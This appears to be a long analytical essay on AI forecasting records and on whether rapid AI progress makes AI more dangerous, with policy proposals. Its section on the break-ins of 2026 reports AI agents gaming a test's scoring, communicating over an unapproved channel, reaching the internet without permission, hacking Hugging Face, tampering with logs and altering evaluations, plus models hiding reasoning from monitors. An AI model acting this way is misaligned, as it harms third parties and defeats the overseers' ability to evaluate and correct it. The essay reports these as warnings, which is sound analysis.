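The largest known error in the surveys concerns mathematics. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. AI did it by autumn 2026, forty years before the first date and eleven before the second. The 2016 group was too optimistic about other tasks. It expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds in 2020 and, in 2021, to fold laundry as well as the best humans. Neither had happened when Alexander wrote.

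### Forecasts with a deadline

Questions that ask for a number on a fixed date avoid the problem with early scoring, because a forecast can turn out too high or too low. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 such questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. Some of the measures of computing power and publications have little to do with AI progress, such as one that counted the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

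The Metaculus forecasts were also not very informative. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site.

Expertise may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists, using forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, which covered several kinds of global risk.

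The Institute's newer panel has repeatedly been too slow about AI:

- The median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. (The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.)
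- In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey had even closed.
- In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and it fell about a year later. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 60% chance is only about 6% a year.

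One early arrival doesn't prove that a 60% forecast was wrong, but three misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. These examples are among the panel's most striking results, though, and its full record may look better.

A group that expected much faster progress made more accurate forecasts. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected AI that can do every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the accuracy of the group's forecasts.

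| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
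| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was a little too high and two were too low. The mathematics forecast was easier for some people, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score from 2% to 24% when they answered. OpenAI also rates the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high, which it did. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was outdated and partly because many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold.

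These respondents were mostly early in their careers and came from the AI Digest's own followers, so they were self-selected for enthusiasm or worry about AI. Even they underestimated revenue. Their accuracy on benchmarks does little to support their date of 2030 for human-level AI, because respondents who expected it after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how long it will take to get from high scores to AI that can do every job.

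AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions by prominent individuals that have reached their deadline. Only one came true, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another failed prediction, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, may have been only a year or two early, since AI wrote most of Google's production code by October 2026. The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its list, like the famous quotations from the 1960s, isn't a representative sample.

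### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts several times and published its reasons, which helps show why such forecasts change. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, give separate estimates.

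| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | the same | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | even odds before 2029 | later |
| November 2026 | the same | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The December forecasts were later than those that came with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought them forward again, partly because of new data. METR had revised its tasks, new models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also changed the finishing line. He had assumed that AI could replace programmers once it had a time horizon of three years at 80% success, and he cut this to one year after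 being impressed by a new model. On a steady trend, that change alone brings the date forward by

$$\log_2 3 \times 4 \text{ months} \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

About a third of the total shift came from a judgement about how good AI has to be, which no measurement settles.

The November revision was larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's findings at Anthropic, which imply that AI alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. All six authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

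A surprise of this size could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Someone who fully trusted the model would start with odds of at most 4 to 96. To make the speed-up more likely than not, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't:

$$\frac{4}{96} \times 24 = 1$$

METR's estimate is not that precise. METR said that a pace of 1.3 would not be surprising, which, with the same 80% share for AI, would mean a speed-up of only about 1.24. The forecasters therefore must have trusted their model much less than its 4% suggests. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts, February 2027, still comes from that model, restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The model had given those futures a very low probability, so there is little reason to trust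 its predictions for them.

Their other methods are simpler and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One continues the recent pace without further acceleration and still gives a date by the end of 2027. The new date therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having begun, but it does depend on the recent pace being real and on the group's estimate of how much better AI must become, which is the kind of estimate that Good got wrong in 1962.

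Good forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and the revisions should go in both directions, as the AI Futures Project's did. Dates that only move later, as Good's did, are a worse sign. The size of the project's revisions is more troubling, because a forecast that moves by more than a year within a few months rests on a small amount of recent evidence, and another report could move it as far back. The forecast's advantage is that it can soon be scored.

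Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys record the dates experts predict but few of their reasons. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most also described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research.

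They disagreed about what comes after that. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of computing power. Since 20 named the risk, at least 11 must have done both. This is consistent, because people can worry about something they think might well not happen. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

Many of the doubts were about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter, and that a model trained on typical examples will tend to produce typical ideas. Two others thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

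The main split was between company researchers and academics. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched earlier objections fail, and their managers encourage them to discuss the subject. Academics remember decades of broken promises, and one said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors, and some company researchers conceded that believers are more likely to leave universities for companies. These explanations could all be true, and 25 interviews can't show which matters most.

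Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. This non-random selection made people who already found the subject important more likely to take part, so 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to the share of all AI researchers who would agree.

Concern inside the companies is at least widespread. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that automated research could make AI develop faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing progress. Because only people who agree with a petition sign it, the number of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues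 disagree.

### Wording, shared evidence and interests

Wording affects answers about catastrophe even more than answers about dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they saw the odds of some other events and then answered in the form "1 in X". People whose answers depend this much on the format have no settled estimate, and a survey's precise median can hide this.

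Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same data. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. Several of Field's participants brought up the same measure unprompted, and the November revision relied on METR more than on any other source. Most of that revision's separate methods also use data about Anthropic, and some use its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or its staff overrate their tools, several forecasts that now seem to confirm one another will all be wrong.

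Some forecasters also have a stake in what people believe. AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. An early forecast makes that case more urgent. Academics who have called the idea far-fetched have reputations to protect. These interests don't make a forecast false, and in 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts to later dates even though this weakened its case. But they are a good reason to give more weight to forecasts with near deadlines and published scores than to forecasts of distant dates, which people can hold for a whole career without being proved wrong.

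## Whether speed makes AI more dangerous

A sudden breakthrough in AI is dangerous if it speeds up threats more than people's ability to deal with them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists technical safety research, deliberation inside the AI company, and society's ability to understand and respond as things that could fall behind. If all of these sped up as much as AI, the breakthrough would add little danger. How much speed matters therefore depends on which of these responses AI can't speed up.

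Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion possible but uncertain. They say it could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, but could also leave society less time to adapt, weaken human control over AI, and let one company or country get far ahead of the rest.

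On the paper's central estimates, AI progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who analysed the simplest model of the feedback loop, also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support for that model. But its account of the harms doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and a tenfold pace is a convenient example for working out what would change.

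### Faults that only testing can reveal

Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights and work out what the model will do, as people can with hand-written rules, so developers learn most of what it does by trying it out.

Tests can miss faults that look obvious afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A bigger test on similar records would not have exposed the fault, because those records also included the prescriptions.

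Rare faults are hard to find for a different reason. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of tasks, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that a given fault affects fewer than about 1 task in 1,000. If customers ran ten million tasks a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. Computers can run thousands of short tests at once, so faster progress need not make this kind of testing worse. But a three-month trial in a real hospital would still take three months. At ten times today's pace, developers would make two and a half years' worth of progress during the trial, and its results would describe a model they had replaced long before it ended.

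Chan and colleagues worry most about faults in a system's goals. In training, an agent that cheats on a task can get the same score as one that solves it. If developers don't notice and give the cheating agent much of the work on the next model, it might "poison" the development of its successors or get around the measures meant to contain it. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice such faults and would gradually lose the expertise to do so. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

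The best reply is that AI can also speed up the search for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and combine several layers of defence. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

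This works as long as AI systems can be checked as fast as they are built. Checking may fall behind, because AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and no simple check shows whether a model has the right aims. Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work alone. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the test, according to a summary of an inquiry by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They then spent days cooperating over an unapproved message board to make the scoring system accept their results. Some of them reached the internet without permission,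 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents took private information from Hugging Face, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they compromised accounts on four services. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the Norwegian news site Digi.no (2026), citing *Reuters*. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was responsible (Stimson, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, 2026). In September, researchers found that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*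 (2026).

A smaller incident on 19 July is more relevant to automated research. Five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Developers rely on evaluations to decide which models to trust, and an agent that can change its own evaluation could hide the faults they are looking for.

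Anthropic disclosed four similar break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models entered real outside systems, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but finds no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

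In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026).

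The table shows how much AI progress would fit into the same delays at ten times today's pace.

| Case | Harm | Delay | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, May | Hijacked user accounts | Up to 4 months | Up to 40 months |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Loss of private information; compromised accounts on four services | About a week | 10 weeks |
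| Claude on a police website, July | One false tip, which ended up marked as spam | 2 months | 20 months |

The delay in the first row runs until the news became public, but the companies may have known earlier. Companies could also shorten these delays by using AI to monitor their agents, but they already have many incidents to review. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm.

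These break-ins happened because the companies' test environments leaked and the models had learned to pursue a task past the point where they should have stopped. Fast progress did not directly cause them, since both faults could occur at any pace. But at a faster pace, AI development would get further before anybody found the faults.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is a more encouraging case, because tests caught the model's faults before customers could use it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Stan reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most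 capable models after the Hugging Face break-in.

Shelving a model would set a company back further if AI progressed faster. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after news of the shelving. At ten times the current pace, a company that stopped for seven weeks would give its rivals the equivalent of 16 months of progress today. Keeping a model from customers also does little to contain it if the company keeps using it for research.

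### Cyberattacks and biology

Attackers and defenders can both use AI, so the danger depends on which side has to wait for something slow. In computer security, much of the work on both sides is digital. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more, because they can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first, though someone still has to install the fixes. Chan and colleagues accept that attack and defence might keep pace in this field, but note that slow organisational procedures could hold defenders back.

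The attacks of autumn 2026 support both points. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate, though AI may not have been involved in all of the breaches. Defenders mostly knew what to do but had not done it everywhere, and better AI alone doesn't solve that problem.

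Many of these attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Defenders with early access to the best models therefore have about four months to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. If all AI development, including the copying of the best models, ran ten times faster, this head start would shrink to about 12 days, which is less time than many organisations take to install an update.

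In biology the difference between the two sides is larger. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new biological threat takes 24 months of research and one month of physical work, while the defence against it takes 12 months of each. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the defence goes from arriving slightly early to arriving almost ten months late:

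| | Research | Physical work | Total today | Total with research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 24 months | 1 month | 25 months | 3.4 months |
| Defence | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 13.2 months |

But attackers need materials and equipment as well as knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences to focus mainly on the purchase and screening of these materials, because such checks work whatever AI can do. Governments can also do some of the slow work early, for example by building production capacity before they know what the threat will be. In the example, a government that had done ten of the twelve months of physical work beforehand would have the defence ready in 3.2 months, just in time. Speed therefore makes biological attacks more dangerous, but much of the extra danger comes from delaying physical preparations.

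### When a small lead becomes a large one

Faster progress turns the same lead in time into a bigger lead in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index's trend of 14 points a year, a developer three months ahead of its rival leads by 3.5 points. If scores rose ten times as fast, three months would be a lead of 35 points, almost the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. A company or country with that lead might be able to do things that no rival could match or even understand.

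Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in military research or cyberspace. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack first, so the prospect of an explosion could cause a war even if no explosion happened. Inside a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to pressure institutions, for example by persuading key officials.

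A lead in AI may be less decisive than the scores suggest. Weapons still need factories and materials, rivals can copy methods, and better AI might help defenders more than attackers. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, after the largest robust jump in AI Impacts' collection, and it did not turn that lead into lasting control over its rivals. This is only a partial test, because the United States had few bombs at first and the bombs could not help design better ones.

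A very fast takeoff makes it hard to prevent both misuse and domination by the leading developer. If rivals copy the leader's AI within days, no one can dominate, but criminals also get dangerous abilities within days. If copying takes months, defenders have time to prepare, but the leader can get very far ahead. At today's pace, a gap of a few months gives defenders some time without giving the leader an overwhelming advantage.

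Narayanan and Kapoor say little about this danger because they leave military AI out of their analysis. They think races between companies are familiar problems that regulators can handle one industry at a time. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was among the more cautious companies and did best, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed. Their argument works when accidents are visible and customers or regulators can punish the company responsible, but it is less reassuring about a secret race between governments.

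### Jobs, institutions and slow adoption

The faster AI removes jobs, the fewer of the losses retirement can absorb. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Suppose AI removes a fifth of the jobs in an occupation. Over 20 years, that is 1% a year, and employers could manage it by not replacing some of the people who retire. Over two years, retirement would cover only 5% of the jobs, so another 15% of the occupation's workers would have to find different work, many of them at the same time.

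Governments are also slow. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, about four months after it happened, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. That is quick for a government, and new laws usually take longer than lawsuits. If AI progress were ten times faster, those four months would bring as much progress as more than three years at today's pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that AI can improve quickly without changing the economy quickly. Developers have to turn a new method into products. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Hanson, cite electricity, which brought factories large gains only after about forty years. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

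That survey is now old, and AI companies' revenue has grown many times over since then. But Narayanan repeated the argument with newer evidence in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* Over about two years, the accuracy of leading agents rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether people can undo its mistakes. Writing and debugging code is only about a third of a software engineer's work, so AI that writes all the code doesn't replace the engineer. Narayanan found that the companies that blamed layoffs on AI had all been under financial pressure. Layoffs are an incomplete measure, though, because a company can also cut jobs by hiring fewer people.

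Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would put most people out of work within months. Narayanan says this argument holds "unless and until" a discontinuity makes future effects very different from past ones, but he thinks self-improving AI would still face most of the same barriers. Trials of a new medicine, for example, often take 10 to 15 years.

The argument is much weaker for harms that don't require wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, but the July break-ins happened during development, before any customer was involved. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved in May, and other agents were still able to break in two months later, so gradual trust may not be enough. Criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, and AI companies adopt their own newest systems faster than anyone else.

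### Waiting for concrete problems

Robin Hanson argues that it is usually better to deal with a problem once it has taken a definite form, because people who wait learn more about it and can save their resources for it. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known enough to do anything useful. Hanson expected clear signs of trouble to appear before it was too late, and he worried that years of early warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones.

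Hanson made one exception to his advice to wait. If AI could suddenly explode in power at one time and place, people would have to act beforehand, because they could do little once it had started. He thought this possible but much less likely than its believers did, so his advice depends partly on his view that progress will not be sudden.

He later estimated that the transition to an economy dominated by AI would last roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to find problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which quotes this estimate, objects that the length of earlier economic transitions reveals little about a new process with different causes. One commenter adds that some of the best ways of testing ordinary software don't easily work on learned models. Another makes the good point, in Hanson's favour, that a system can't use superintelligence to hide its growth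 before it becomes superintelligent, so its owners have a chance to notice.

The events of 2026 partly support Hanson. Concrete problems appeared before any catastrophe, and companies responded by changing their tests, pausing training and shelving a model. By his own standard the time to wait is over, since researchers can now study faults in real systems. It is less clear whether the warning came early enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable agents may be harder to catch, in which case a fall in known incidents would not show that the faults had gone. If progress ran ten times faster, developments that Hanson expects to take a decade might take a year.

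### Harm without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how AI could permanently take power away from people without any sudden step. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, spend their money elsewhere or refuse to carry out orders. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments need people less, and people lose that influence. This could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or any company getting far ahead.

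The losses could also reinforce one another. An industry that makes most of its money without workers can spend some of it lobbying for laws that favour more automation. A government that raises most of its taxes from that industry has less reason to refuse. Each decision may look sensible to the people who make it, and competitors may overtake anyone who holds back. Eventually people might have too little influence left to reverse the process.

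This argument is about incentives, and nobody has been able to test it on a whole society. States that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial comparison, since they need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say in government. But people in democracies could still vote to tax AI companies or share out ownership of the companies, and slow change would give them longer to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen problems such as inequality and the concentration of power, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

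Extra time helps only if people agree about what is going wrong. That can be hard, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of social media shows. After years of research, experts still dispute how much harm its algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of influence might provoke less resistance than a sudden disaster such as a plane crash, because it has no obvious victim and no obvious company to blame. In his keynote, Narayanan agrees that AI which owned companies and hired and fired people would be catastrophic for democracy even if it did what its makers intended, but he thinks people can still choose not to let this happen.

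The harms therefore depend on speed to very different degrees:

| Harm | Extra danger from speed | What would remain if progress were slow |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in an AI system's aims | Large, if AI builds its successors before people finish testing | Faults that tests don't reveal |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate, mostly where organisations are slow to install fixes | More attacks on badly protected systems |
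| Biological attacks | Large, unless the physical defences are ready beforehand | Wider access to dangerous knowledge |
| One group gaining decisive power | Large, because a short lead becomes a big one | A gradual concentration of power |
| Mass job losses | Large if companies adopt AI quickly, small if they don't | Lower demand for some kinds of work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Small | Nearly all of the danger |

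### What Chan and colleagues propose

The warning paper recommends that governments prepare before an explosion begins, because it would move faster than normal lawmaking. Its first priority is for governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and what incidents occur. They could also place independent auditors inside companies, much as American regulators keep inspectors at nuclear power stations. METR's stay at Anthropic was a voluntary version of this, but Anthropic could remove the most informative evidence from the published report.

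The second priority is to be able to slow or stop automated research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, lists a "speed limit on capabilities growth" as one option. Governments could also require companies to do risky work on computers with no outside connection, and prepare ways to halt particular computing jobs in data centres. International agreements would need ways to check that other countries were complying. The third priority is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better medical defences and legal limits on how governments use AI.

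Several of these measures would help at any pace of progress. Properly isolated computers would probably have prevented the July break-ins, and incident reports are useful whether or not an explosion follows. A speed limit is harder to justify if progress stays gradual, since it would delay medical and other benefits. It would also need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the cost of delay, and warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

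Narayanan and Kapoor object more strongly to measures that put control of AI in a few hands. Such control might help against a superintelligent system, but if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, concentrated power becomes one of the main dangers, and limiting access increases that danger. They would rather spread powerful AI widely and strengthen society's defences. They also support more transparency about AI, which they think helps whichever view of its future is right.

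## Observations that would tell a sudden takeoff from gradual progress

A speed limit on AI is easier to justify if a sudden takeoff is coming than if progress will stay gradual, so governments would like to know early which one they face. There are three broad views about the next several years:

- Discontinuity: AI leaps ahead in a single step.
- Fast continuous progress: AI transforms the world within a few years without any such leap.
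- Slowdown or bust: progress levels off because the methods reach their limits or the money runs out.

An observation helps to choose between sudden takeoff and gradual progress only if people who hold the two views would have given it different probabilities. A reader can update by multiplying the starting probability of each view by the probability of the observation if that view is true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

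| | Discontinuity | Fast continuous progress | Slowdown or bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a record AI score within six months | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| Probability after a record | 20% | 54% | 26% |
| Chance of no record for a year, despite rising spending | 15% | 2% | 40% |
| Probability after a year without a record | 19% | 6% | 75% |

A new record is weak evidence either way because everyone expected one. A year without a record would be evidence against fast continuous progress, but it would barely weaken the case for a sudden jump, which can follow a quiet period.

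At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, both sides could explain away unwelcome evidence. AI models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a basic limit, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. A rise in the share of research tasks that are automated is just as ambiguous. It could mean that AI will soon automate the rest, or only that companies automated the easy tasks first. People who can explain either outcome equally well learn nothing from it, so they need to write down beforehand how likely they think each outcome is.

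### World output

The best-known measurable test is Paul Christiano's from 2018, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In a slow takeoff there should also be an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for past exceptions to this pattern. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in 4,000, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual by historical standards, though estimates of output that far back are rough.

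The test is clear, but its result would probably come too late to be useful. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. We would know that takeoff was slow only after output had doubled in four years, and that it was fast only when a one-year doubling was under way. In both cases AI would already have transformed the economy. People could also lose control of AI before output rises much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects growth to stay ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone.

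The test also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If world output grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it has to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double in four years. Someone who expects AI to replace the best researchers in 2027, and output to double every year soon afterwards, should therefore expect a "fast" takeoff on this test. That would be true even if every AI model were only slightly better than the one before, because the economy would not have had time to use the weaker models.

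### AI revenue before takeoff

Christiano later proposed evidence that would be available sooner. If takeoff is gradual, AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, whereas in a sudden takeoff it might still be earning very little at that point.

Suppose that someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks AI's yearly economic value just beforehand could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion. (Christiano's low end represents something like ten people in a basement.) That range covers six tenfold steps, and suppose each is equally likely. When AI reaches $1 billion a year without a takeoff, it has passed two of the six steps, so this person gave only a 4 in 6 chance of getting that far. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff was sure that AI would get there. The evidence therefore favours the gradual view by a factor of 6/4, or 3/2. For a yearly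 value of $V$ dollars, the factor is

$$\frac{6}{13 - \log_{10} V}$$

| Yearly value reached without a takeoff | Chance of getting there if takeoff is sudden | Factor in favour of a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 67% | 1.5 |
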